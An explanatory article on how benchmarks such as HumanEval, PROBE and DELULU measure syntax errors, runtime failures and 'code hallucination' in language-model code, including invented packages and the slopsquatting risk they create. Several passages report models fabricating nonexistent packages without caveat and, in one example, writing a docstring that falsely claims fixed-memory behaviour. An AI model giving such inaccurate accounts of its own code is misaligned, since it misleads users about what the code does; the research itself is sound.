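# Code hallucination and functional incorrectness in language-model code: what HumanEval+ and similar benchmarks measure

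## How code from a language model is produced and checked

In code generation, a language model turns a description in ordinary language into a program. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the same models that write prose can also write programs. Programmers now use them in code editors, in chat windows and as agents that edit and run whole projects. The code is often good, but it can also crash, or run without error and return a wrong result. Sometimes it calls a function or imports a library that does not exist, which many researchers call code hallucination.

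Researchers measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems whose answers are marked automatically. One of the most widely used is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A benchmark score depends on the model, on how researchers processed its output before marking it, and on what they counted as success, so "90% of the model's code was valid" can mean quite different things in two studies.

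### From prompt to program

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Picking the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) gives one fixed answer. Most evaluations instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. The same prompt can then produce both working and broken programs across repeated runs.

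In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained further on public code. For three example problems, the chance that a single answer passed the tests was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Generating code token by token does not include running the program or looking up whether a function exists. An agent can do both, but only because someone has connected the model to tools.

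The prompt for a small programming task usually has two parts, a function signature and a docstring. The signature is the line that gives the function's name and inputs. The docstring, which comes below it, is in practice a short note in plain English. *PEP 257*, the Python community's docstring conventions (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), defines it as a string literal that is the first statement of a function, class, method or module. It recommends that a function's docstring cover its behaviour, arguments and return value, and any restrictions on when a programmer may call it. These restrictions matter for marking because a program can hardly be wrong on an input that the task rules out. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the signature is `incr_list(l: list)` and the docstring asks for the list with every element increased by 1. The model has to write the function's body, which in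 this case is a single line.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the top of a Python file, it writes more of the file and does not stop when the function is finished. Chen and colleagues therefore cut Codex off as soon as it began a new line with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training on requests and suitable responses. It answers as a chat assistant does, and tends to write an introductory sentence, then the program between code fences (the triple backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown), then an explanation. When Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, had eleven such models translate programs from one language to another, between 26.4% and 73.7% of the outputs needed processing before only code was left. Some had a closing fence but no opening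 one. Everything the model returns is the raw output, and extraction is the step that takes the program out of it. Stopping Codex at the next `def` was an earlier, simple way of deciding which text counted as the answer.

Developers often release a model in both base and instruction-tuned variants. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), for instance, compares both variants of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. A score reported for "DeepSeek-Coder" is hard to interpret without knowing which variant the researchers ran and with what prompt.

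### What reads and runs the code

Before a program can run, a parser has to work out its structure according to the grammar of the language. If the text breaks the grammar, the parser reports a syntax error and nothing runs. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* gives the example `while True print('Hello world')`, which lacks a colon. The same chapter separates syntax errors from exceptions, which arise while a grammatical program is running. The expression `4 + spam*3` parses, but if `spam` is undefined, Python stops with a NameError when it evaluates the expression. Adding the text `'2'` to the number 2 stops it with a TypeError. Such failures are generally called runtime errors.

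In languages such as C and Rust, a compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs. It also rejects many programs that are grammatical but inconsistent, such as those that use an undeclared variable or a value of the wrong type.

Benchmarks use unit tests to check whether a program does its job. Each test calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Most benchmarks also include a reference solution, a program that they treat as correct. Comparing the text of the model's program with the reference solution would not be a reliable check, because two programs can behave identically with almost no lines in common.

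### Five checks and five failures

A piece of generated code can face five checks, in this order:

1. Extraction: does the raw output contain code, and can the evaluator get it out?
2. Parsing or compilation: is it a program in the target language?
3. Execution: does it run to the end without an error?
4. Testing: does it return what the unit tests expect?
5. Untested inputs: is it also right on the allowed inputs that no test tried?

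A small task shows how they differ.

```python
def second_largest(numbers: list):
    """Return the second-largest of the different values in numbers.
    numbers holds at least two different values.
    """
```

Suppose the benchmark has two unit tests.

```python
assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

A suitable reference solution is `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`. `set` drops the repeats, `sorted` puts the remaining numbers in ascending order, and `[-2]` takes the second-to-last. A model might give any of the following five answers.

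A model may answer in prose, such as "Remove the repeats, sort what is left and take the second-to-last value." The method is right, but the answer contains no code to extract.

**The missing-colon answer.**

```python
def second_largest(numbers)
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

The evaluator can extract this code, but the parser rejects it at the end of the first line. With one more character, it would match the reference solution.

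**The undefined-name answer.**

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(set(numbers))
    return order[-2]
```

This code parses, and Python loads the definition without an error because it looks up names in a function's body only when the function runs. The first call raises a NameError because the variable is named `ordered`, not `order`, so an evaluator who only loaded the file would have missed the mistake.

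**The wrong-index answer.**

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[1]
```

This code runs, and it passes the first test by luck, because the second smallest of three different numbers is also the second largest. On the four-number list, it returns 2 instead of the expected 3.

**The duplicates answer.**

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
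```

The function passes both tests, but on `[9, 9, 4]` it returns 9 when it should return 4 according to the docstring. Neither test contains a repeated number, so the benchmark counts the wrong program as a success, an error called a false acceptance.

The order in which the checks catch faults is a poor guide to how serious the faults are. The missing colon is caught early and is quick to fix. The duplicates answer passes every automatic check, and its fault would surface only when someone used the function on real data.

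*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark of 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages, sorts results in nearly this way, into No Code, No Compile, Error, Timeout, Failed and Passed. Timeout covers programs still running after three times as long as the slowest reference solution took on its longest test. It belongs with execution, though it includes both endless loops and programs that would eventually have reached the right answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, ran out of time on 20% of its Python tests and returned a wrong result on 18%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 5% and 23%. The prompt asked only for code between a pair of tags, and No Code rounded to zero for every model in every language.

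Their results also show that the same mistake can be caught at different checks in different languages. An undefined name gets past Python's parser and fails in execution, whereas in C the compiler catches it. For Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, compilation failures made up 1% of results in Python, 25% in C and 42% in Rust, while runtime errors made up 17% in Python, 5% in C and 13% in Rust. Earlier detection does not explain the whole difference. The model also passed fewer tests in C and Rust, and Nogueira and colleagues point to the stricter rules of compiled languages and, for Rust, a probable shortage of training data. A near-zero rate of syntax failures in Python is still weak evidence that the code is carefully written.

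A program that passes one check can still fail the next. When Nogueira and colleagues sent error messages back to the models and allowed two rounds of repair, compilation failures in Rust fell by eight percentage points on average, while passes rose by seven points and wrong outputs by three.

### What "valid", "executable" and "correct" cover

Researchers have no shared vocabulary for these stages. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, describes "validity" as a measure of whether code was syntactically correct, compilable or executable, which are three different standards.

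The lowest level of checking is parsing alone. *code_transformed* (2025), a study of how language models influence coding style, checks Python with the standard function `ast.parse`, which parses a program without running it, and C and C++ with a compiler set only to check the code. This tests syntactic validity in the strict sense, though the C++ compiler checks more than `ast.parse` because it also rejects undeclared variables.

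*Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) counts code as valid only if the Python interpreter runs it without error. This is stricter than a syntax check, because a NameError also makes code invalid. The study tested three tools on HumanEval. GitHub Copilot produced valid code for 91.5% of the problems, Amazon CodeWhisperer for 90.2% and ChatGPT for 93.3%. The shares that passed every test were 46.3%, 31.1% and 65.2% respectively. The best and worst scores differed by about three percentage points on validity and 34 on correctness, though the tools are now long out of date. *DSL-Bench* (2026), which tests models on specialised languages, reports a similar gap directly, as the pass rate on a syntax check minus the pass rate on a check of meaning.

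"Executable" is the least settled of the three words. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), it means that the code compiles, with no syntax errors, type errors, undeclared variables or linker errors (failures to join the compiled pieces into one program). *CodeSpecBench* (2026), where models write checkable descriptions of what existing code should do, uses "syntactically executable" for output that can run inside the project's test system, whatever its meaning. *LLM4Cov* (2026), on code for testing chip designs, has a "Syn Pass" score that requires code to compile and complete a simulation as well as have valid syntax.

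*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) uses "executable" in the sense furthest from the everyday one. It counts an answer as "directly executable" if the online judge of LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems, accepted the model's raw output unchanged. The output had to contain no code fences or explanation, and it had to parse, run and pass the site's tests. A drop in that figure could therefore come from added code fences, added explanation, or code that failed to parse or run, although the term suggests only a failure to run.

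"Correct" nearly always means that the program passed the tests, as it does for Chen and colleagues. Studies differ, however, in how they score partial success. The wrong-index answer passes one of two tests, so it scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule. It would score 50% in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the share of tests passed as its main measure. The choice of measure affects real results considerably. In the 2023 comparison, Copilot solved 46.3% of the problems completely, while its average share of tests passed was 59.85%.

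Applied to the five answers above, the definitions sort them like this:

| Phrase | Work | Answers that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the syntax check | *code_transformed* | undefined-name, wrong-index, duplicates |
| Valid | *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* | wrong-index, duplicates |
| Executable | *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* | wrong-index, duplicates |
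| Directly executable | *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* | duplicates |
| Correct | Chen and colleagues | duplicates |

A program is functionally correct in the full sense if it does what the task asks on every allowed input, and a finite set of tests can only estimate that. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe an incorrect ChatGPT program that passed all of HumanEval's tests for its problem. The task was to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The program sorted the elements, but its last line converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order.

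## Code hallucination and ordinary programming error

The wrong programs for the `second_largest` task all used real parts of Python, such as `sorted` and list indexes, and a programmer could fix any of them in a minute. Suppose a model instead began its answer with `from statistics import second_largest`. Python has a `statistics` module, but it contains no such function, so the program stops at that line with an ImportError. Many researchers would call the made-up import a hallucination and the missing colon an error. They disagree about many of the cases in between, and published rates of code hallucination depend heavily on which failures each study counts as hallucinations.

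The word "hallucination" comes from psychology and pathology, where it means perceiving something that is absent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how language-model researchers adopted it for fluent text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its input. Someone has to judge whether a sentence of prose is faithful, but the fact that code can be run suggests a much simpler criterion for code.

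### Competing definitions

*CodeHalu* (2024) defines code as hallucinated if it looks plausible but executes incorrectly or fails to meet the requirements. A machine can apply this rule to thousands of programs by running them, without human judgement. The drawback is that the rule counts nearly every plausible-looking bug as a hallucination, including the wrong-index answer. *CodeHalu* sorts its cases into mapping, naming, resource and logic hallucinations. The most common type was logic hallucinations, which programmers would ordinarily call bugs.

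In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Fang Liu, Yang Liu and colleagues (2024) count code as hallucinated when it explicitly contradicts an established fact, whether from the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge. They want to include cases where the model failed to retain or recall information, and exclude cases where it had the information but reasoned badly from it. Because a finished program doesn't show which of these happened, they count only immediate and obvious contradictions, which they consider unlikely to come from faulty reasoning.

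One example is a HumanEval problem about a made-up number sequence, in which the task sets the value at position 1 to 3. One program sets that value to 1 instead. Another starts correctly but crashes when it reads a list element it has not computed yet. Both programs are wrong, but only the first, which contradicts the task, is a hallucination. Under this definition, syntax errors, unfinished programs and logical mistakes are ordinary errors rather than hallucinations.

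The rule can be hard to apply. Another HumanEval problem is to combine two strings of binary digits with XOR, which gives 0 when the digits match and 1 when they differ. CodeLlama-7B wrote a program that gives 0 only when both digits are 1, so two zeros produce 1. Fang Liu and colleagues classify this as a conflict with computer theory. They concede that the model might have recalled XOR correctly and made a mistake in writing the code, though they think this less likely.

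Gao and colleagues define code hallucination as plausible output that relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". Their table of types is broader than this definition suggests, since it includes a program that uses bubble sort when the user asked for merge sort, although both algorithms are real. They also list distinguishing hallucinations from ordinary mistakes as one of the field's open problems.

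*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the narrowest of these definitions. It defines a code error as a defect in a program whose algorithms and functions are real and whose task is solvable. A code hallucination is an ungrounded answer, one that relies on something nonexistent or claims something that cannot be true. The paper calls a hallucination absolute if it could never be true, such as a claim that a compressor can shrink every possible file without loss. A relative hallucination is false now but could become true, such as a reference to a package that nobody has published.

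Applied to a few simple cases, the definitions give different verdicts on whether the code is hallucinated:

| Code | *CodeHalu* | Fang Liu and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misnamed variable, `order` for `ordered` | yes | yes | no |
| Loop that stops one step early | yes, if a test fails | usually no | no |
| Import of a module that does not exist | yes | yes | yes |
| Pointless line in a program that passes its tests | no | yes | no |
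| Working code with a comment that promises the impossible | no | only if the conflict is obvious | yes |

The invented import is the only case on which all three agree.

### How the definition changes the count

For *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write five answers each to 500 problems from HumanEval and a larger collection, APPS. Twenty annotators checked the 15,000 answers in pairs, with a third person settling disagreements, and marked 6,683 (45%) as hallucinated. Jia and colleagues use the word for code that is syntactically correct but semantically wrong, and their annotators built the list of types by labelling "plausible error types", so the wrong-index answer would qualify. Their figure is therefore closer to a failure rate than to a rate of invention. The wide definition suits their purpose of training a tool that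 points programmers to suspicious lines, because a programmer wants to find the faulty line whatever its cause.

A comparison across studies mixes the definition with the models and the tasks. The data from Fang Liu and colleagues make it possible to hold those fixed. They collected 3,120 programs from five models, the strongest of them GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and spent about 300 person-hours labelling them. The programs answered HumanEval and CoderEval, a set of 460 Python and Java tasks from real open-source projects. Three counts are possible:

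- 1,962 programs, or 63%, failed their tests. A definition based on execution would count nearly all of these.
- 1,134 programs, or 36%, contained an obvious conflict with the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge.
- At most about 315 programs, or 10%, got a fact about a library or project wrong. This is the category where invented functions and modules belong, although it also includes misuse of real ones.

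The same programs therefore have a hallucination rate of 63%, 36% or something below 10%.

The rate of hallucination also depends on the tasks. Per 100 programs, the annotators found about 21 hallucinated passages on HumanEval, 39 on the Python half of CoderEval and 51 on the Java half. HumanEval problems need only Python's built-in functions and standard library, so models have little occasion to invent a package. CoderEval functions often depend on other code in the same project, which the prompts left out, so the models had to guess at names they hadn't seen. Users can therefore learn little from a high HumanEval score about how often a model makes up dependencies.

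Contradicting the request was the largest category, at 40% of the hallucinated passages. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (2024), which examines code written for whole projects, gives a similar figure of 44% for conflicts with the task's requirements. A large share of what these studies call hallucination is therefore code that does something other than what the user asked, without inventing anything.

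### The perfect-debugger test

Dasu and colleagues propose a practical test for separating code hallucination from ordinary programming error. It uses an imaginary perfect debugger, who finds every fault and knows every repair but may not change what the code relies on. A program contains an error if this debugger can fix it, and a hallucination if the only repair is to replace what the program relies on.

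An off-by-one bound is easy to classify as an ordinary programming error. Quicksort, for example, is a real algorithm, and a version with a wrong boundary in its partition step needs a small correction that leaves the algorithm unchanged.

An invented import is almost as easy to classify. `torchtext` is a real Python library, but it has no module called `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, so there is nothing to debug and the import has to be removed. The test gives the same result for code that claims to factor numbers quickly by a method that does not exist. The lines may all run, but changing them cannot make the claim true.

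A real function used for the wrong purpose is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks for the spaces to be removed from a string, and the model answers with `text.strip()`, which in Python removes only the spaces at the two ends. Dasu and colleagues treat such a case as an error if the function could satisfy the request on some reading, and the user might well have meant only the spaces at the ends. If the model added a comment to the same code saying that `strip` removes every space, they would count the answer as a hallucination, because the comment describes behaviour that the function does not have.

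A call to a function that a library has since removed is even harder to classify. On the current version, the debugger would have to replace the call with something else, which makes it a hallucination. On an older version, the same line works. Gao and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a program calls `torch.compile()` on a version of PyTorch released before that function existed. They classify this as an environment conflict, separate from false beliefs about a library. The test is best read as requiring a fixed version. If the request names a version that lacks the function, or the project pins one, the call is ungrounded. If neither specifies a version, the model has written correct code for an older version of the library, and calling that an invention seems unfair.

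### Requests that no program can satisfy

On an ordinary task, a wrong answer may be a bug or a fabrication, and someone has to decide which. Dasu and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning impossible tasks. Any program presented as a solution is ungrounded, so they only need to check whether the model identifies the task as impossible.

They wrote 270 such requests by hand, in six programming languages, each with a one-sentence note explaining why nobody could satisfy it. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct values in a data stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package, function, compiler setting or protocol that does not exist. A smaller group contained misspelt package names, libraries from the wrong language, altered versions of classic problems, and open tasks with no made-up name. For some of these, a good answer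 solved the task, for example by correcting the spelling.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on impossible requests, so Dasu and colleagues added 91 solvable controls. Each changes an impossible request slightly, for instance by replacing a fictional package with a real one that does the same job. The researchers tested 17 open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on all 361 prompts.

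Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, used the prompt and the note explaining the impossibility to label each of the 6,137 responses as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. A response that warned the user and then wrote the impossible code anyway counted as a hallucination. To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the two sets agreed on 94% of outcomes.

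Across all models, 54% of the responses to the impossible requests were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and 15% were other grounded answers, such as a corrected package name. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 23%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, at 90%. On the controls, which had real solutions, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so they were rarely overcautious. They also hallucinated on 5% of the controls.

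The benefit of a larger model depended on the type of request:

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Large models were much better at recognising a famous impossibility, but only somewhat better at noticing that a well-formed name does not refer to anything real. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fabricated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 did so on half of them, though it sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning and gave no answer.

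Visible flaws helped the models avoid errors: they accepted a misspelt real package name 14% of the time, but a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. Requests phrased as material for internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so part of that gap could come from other differences between the requests, although the ordering held when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

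Two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no caveat. In another 19%, the model's output included a warning that something might be wrong and then continued.

Dasu and colleagues also asked when each hallucination would be discovered. About 47% would fail because the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. Another 43% would compile and run, with the falsehood only in a comment, a name or the explanation around the code. These figures come from the judge's labels, and nobody ran the programs, but a manual check confirmed 29 of 30 labels. The 43% also depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark, since the share was 80% among hallucinations on theoretical impossibilities and 18% among those on nonexistent packages and features.

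The study includes no closed frontier models, so its rates may not hold for the assistants that most people pay for. The judge saw the note explaining why each request was impossible, which could have biased it towards the expected verdict. Each model answered each prompt only once. Models up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form and larger ones at full precision, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from compression. All 270 requests were designed as traps, so the 54% measures how often models hallucinate on such requests, not how often they do so in a normal day's work.

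### Invented package names

A made-up package name can create a security risk as well as break a program. Programmers get much of their code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. On most registries, anyone can publish a package under an unused name. If a model keeps recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name. A developer who follows the suggestion and installs the package then runs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting.

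The attack works only if models repeat the package names they invent, because the attacker has to guess a name in advance. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured package hallucination across 576,000 code samples. According to Dasu and colleagues, Spracklen's team found that the invented names often recur.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, did a similar study for Rust that included closed models. They gave 2,794 programming tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three open models, extracted every crate reference from the answers, and checked each name against a list of real crates. Of 48,494 references, 10,779 (22%) were not on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 27%. The tasks were ordinary and had no planted names, so the figure at first appears to be the natural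 rate, which the trap requests cannot measure.

This rate is probably well above the true rate of invention. Zheng and colleagues found that 45% of the missing names were real modules that the code had referred to as if they were separate crates. The two most frequent were `thread` and `duration`, both in Rust's standard library. Under the perfect-debugger test these are ordinary errors, because the module exists and only the path to it is wrong. Excluding them would lower the rate to roughly 12%.

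Some of the rest may not be the models' errors. Half of the ten most frequent names are ordinary Rust types with a stray `t` in front, such as `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which looks like the result of the extraction script misreading a tab character. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their parser can mistake other identifiers for crates.

The remaining names pose a problem for the debugger test. Excluding the misplaced modules, 41% of the unmatched names differed from a real crate by only one or two characters, as with `downcast-ref` for `downcast-rs`. Under the test, these names are hallucinations because the debugger would have to replace the crate, but a programmer making so small a change would say they had fixed a typo. The distinction hardly matters for security, since an attacker can register a near miss as easily as a wholly new name. In Python and JavaScript, by contrast,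 Spracklen and colleagues found that nearly half of the invented names were at least six edits away from any real one.

The danger also depends on the language's tools. Rust downloads a crate only if the developer, or an agent acting for them, lists it in the project's configuration file; mentioning it in a source file is not enough. The crate can then run code during the build, before anyone starts the program. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many of the names an attacker could exploit, so their rate describes confusion in the code, not successful attacks.

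Checking each name against the registry is an incomplete defence, because a package that exists may not do what the model claims. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package of that name, so it would pass the check, but the package is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

### Hallucinations confirmed by running the code

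One of these studies bases its verdict on a judge's reading and the other on a list of names, rather than on running the program. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and confirmed every example by running the code. They took real code from public GitHub projects, removed a short piece from the middle, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a false version of that piece with exactly one element changed. The change could be an invented method, a parameter the function does not accept, an undefined variable or a nonexistent import. They kept an example only if the original file ran cleanly and the altered file stopped with the expected type of error. After human experts reviewed the examples, 1,951 in seven languages remained.

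Each model must fill the gap. The best of the 11 open models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, succeeded on 84.5% of the distinct gaps. Imports were the hardest at 77%, compared with 85% to 91% for the other categories, which fits what Dasu and colleagues found about plausible names.

Erfanian and colleagues also tested whether stronger models could detect the false versions. A judge model passed an example only if it accepted the original code and rejected the altered code. Claude 4.5 Opus passed 92% of all examples and 83% of those with a false import. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, passed 52% overall. Having a second model review the code is therefore a useful check, but it is least reliable for imported names, which matter most for security.

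The benchmark gains certainty by covering fewer kinds of error. It excludes off-by-one mistakes, faulty logic and outdated functions because no single error message identifies them. Erfanian and colleagues call the result a lower bound on how common hallucination is. That is true of the types it covers, but they also selected examples that other models had got wrong, which raises failure rates. So the best model's failure to fill 15.5% of the gaps provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate for everyday code.

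Not all of those failures were hallucinations, even though the benchmark was built around hallucination. A failed completion might contain an invented name or an ordinary bug. Only 1% of the same model's completions resembled the planted false version more than the original, but that measure misses anything else the model might have invented, so the true share of hallucinations is uncertain.

### What a failed or passed test can reveal

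Fang Liu and colleagues cross-tabulated the two for their 3,120 programs:

| | Failed the tests | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 1,063 | 71 |
| Contains none | 899 | 1,087 |

Under a fairly broad definition of hallucination, 54% of the programs that failed contained one. A failure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a program contains a hallucination or only an ordinary programming error. Under a narrower definition that counts only invented or impossible things, hallucinations make up a much smaller part of the failures.

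An error message is limited evidence of whether a failure is a hallucination or an ordinary programming error. In DELULU, an AttributeError corresponds to an invented method because the researchers changed only the method name. In ordinary use, Python raises the same error when a program calls a real list method on a variable that holds `None` instead of a list. An ImportError may mean that a package does not exist or that it isn't installed on that machine. Code that runs but returns a wrong result produces no error message. To tell an ordinary error from a hallucination, someone has to look up what the code relies on, which unit tests don't do.

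A pass leaves a different gap. Among the 1,158 programs that passed, 71 contained a hallucination as Fang Liu and colleagues define it. Some of these are fairly harmless, such as a line that can never run. The more troubling case is a program that returns the right values and makes a false claim about itself. A model could answer the impossible request to count different values in fixed memory like this:

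```python
def count_distinct(stream):
    """Count the different values, using a fixed amount of memory."""
    return len(set(stream))
```

The count is correct for every ordinary list, so a test that compares return values will pass. But `set` stores every distinct value, so its memory use grows with the data. The docstring describes the function as using fixed memory, as the user requested, but the program may run out of memory on the first really large stream.

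## Why models write code that does not compile, run or do what was asked

A language model writes code by adding one likely token after another, and this same process can produce a missing colon, an invented package or a docstring that describes something impossible. Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, but different causes can produce the same broken program. The most useful evidence therefore comes from changing one thing, such as adding a compiler, and recording which failures disappear.

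### How failures divide by model and language

*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 programming languages, using LeetCode's own judge. Compile errors made up 63% of rejected submissions. They were the most common failure for every model, but stronger models had a smaller share of compile errors among their failures and relatively more runtime errors and wrong answers.

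All nine models were small, at 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the best of them, Yi-Coder 9B, averaged only 24% correctness. Arefin does not break the failures down by language, so the 63% covers C++ and Swift as well as Python and Ruby. Results differ in other studies. In *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends a contest benchmark to several languages, wrong answers were the most common type of failure for every model.

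The strength of the models explains much of the disagreement. For PROBE, Nogueira and colleagues ran stronger and weaker models on the same contest problems. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in each kind of failure, leaving out timeouts:

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini: compile error | Runtime error | Wrong answer | Qwen2.5 14B: compile error | Runtime error | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
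| Python | 0 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 17 | 34 |
| Java | 2 | 3 | 24 | 18 | 9 | 33 |
| C++ | 3 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 32 |
| Rust | 6 | 3 | 21 | 42 | 13 | 17 |

Most of GPT-4.1 mini's failures are wrong answers, whatever the language, but more than half of Qwen2.5 14B's failures in Rust are programs that do not compile.

### Why Python programs fail later

Python finds some mistakes only at run time that a C++ or Rust compiler would reject beforehand, such as the undefined name in the `second_largest` answer. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists AttributeError and TypeError among the common errors in Python, and much the same mistakes in C++ as undeclared identifiers and mismatched function calls. This difference in timing can have a large effect on the split between compile and runtime errors. When models translated programs into Python for *CodeTransBenchmark*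 (2026), under 0.2% of the results had compile errors and 31.6% had runtime errors.

A model that rarely confuses names and types makes few such mistakes that could become runtime errors. This would explain why GPT-4.1 mini has hardly more runtime errors in Python than in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B has nearly six times as many. In *Multi-LCB*, however, runtime errors were far more frequent in Java, C# and Go, where programs have to parse their input explicitly, than in Python. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) breaks down the Python failures of four models, and for three of them syntax errors outnumbered runtime errors. For Gemini 2.5, the shares were 17% and 2%. Wrong answers were the largest group for all four models.

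Compiled languages also differ in which faults they catch. A second study, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), sorted 86,726 compile and runtime errors from seven models by cause. Numbers too large for their type accounted for 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but about 5% in Java and C. Rust stopped the program when this happened, whereas the other languages carried on with a corrupted value. A low rate of runtime errors can therefore mean that the same faults led to wrong answers instead. Badly handled input caused 26% of runtime errors in Java and 1% in C, because the usual C input function skips blank space and line breaks that a Java program may fail on.

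### Training on likely text

A model's main training consists only of predicting the next token, without compiling or running any code. The model learns the rules of a programming language only as far as they appear as patterns in the training data.

Models may learn syntax more easily than types because published code repeats the same syntax rules constantly. Nearly every opening bracket, for example, has a closing one. Whether a variable holds a number or text, however, may depend on a line far above it. If this explanation is right, models should make few syntax errors and many type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in six open models writing TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with types that a compiler checks. Syntax accounted for 6% of the compile errors and failed type checks for 94%.

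Missing imports are another sign of imitation. A C++ program has to start with lines naming the parts of the standard library it uses. Nogueira and colleagues found that leaving these lines out caused 57% of all compile errors in C++, and 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. One program by GPT-4.1 mini used the number type `uint32_t` without including the file that defines it. The researchers suggest that some models may have trained on many LeetCode submissions, which often lack these lines. A model that learned from such code would be accurately copying incomplete programs. But this mistake accounted for only one of the 102 compile errors made by GPT-oss 120B, a newer open model.

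A base model, which has only learned to continue text, can produce syntactically invalid code when given an instruction. In *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific code, syntax errors made up 85% to 87% of the StarCoder2 models' failures. The paper links this to their lack of instruction tuning. GPT-4o failed mostly with runtime errors during the tests.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In training, the model continues existing text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. For example, after a model calls a function that does not exist, its next lines will probably use that function's result. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias, among the main causes of code hallucination.

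### Scarce and outdated knowledge

Models have more trouble learning patterns in code from few examples. Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, is much rarer in public code than Python. *InCoder-32B* (2026) presents a model trained for industrial code. On one Verilog benchmark, 71% of the model's failures were compile or syntax errors, such as malformed numbers and mismatched bit widths. In *IndustryCode* (2026), which covers specialised industrial languages, syntax errors were the largest group of failures at 33%, while invented functions and other hallucinations made up 20% and faulty reasoning 8%. For Python, by contrast, *CodeEval* (2026) reports an average syntax error rate of 1.8%.

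Rare languages are often strict as well, which makes the effects of rarity and strictness hard to separate. OCaml and Haskell, for example, are scarce in training data and have demanding type systems. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 40% to 60% of programs in these two languages failed to compile, whichever model wrote them. The results for InCoder-32B are weak evidence that familiarity matters in its own right. On VeriRepair, a code-repair benchmark, 79% of the model's failures compiled but did not pass the tests, possibly because a repair task supplies an example of the right syntax for the model to copy.

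A model's knowledge can also be out of date. If a library changes a function after the training data ends, the model is still most likely to write the old call, and more training on the same data would only make that more likely. Private code causes a similar problem because the model has never seen the functions it is supposed to call. Gao and colleagues therefore expect more hallucination with private code.

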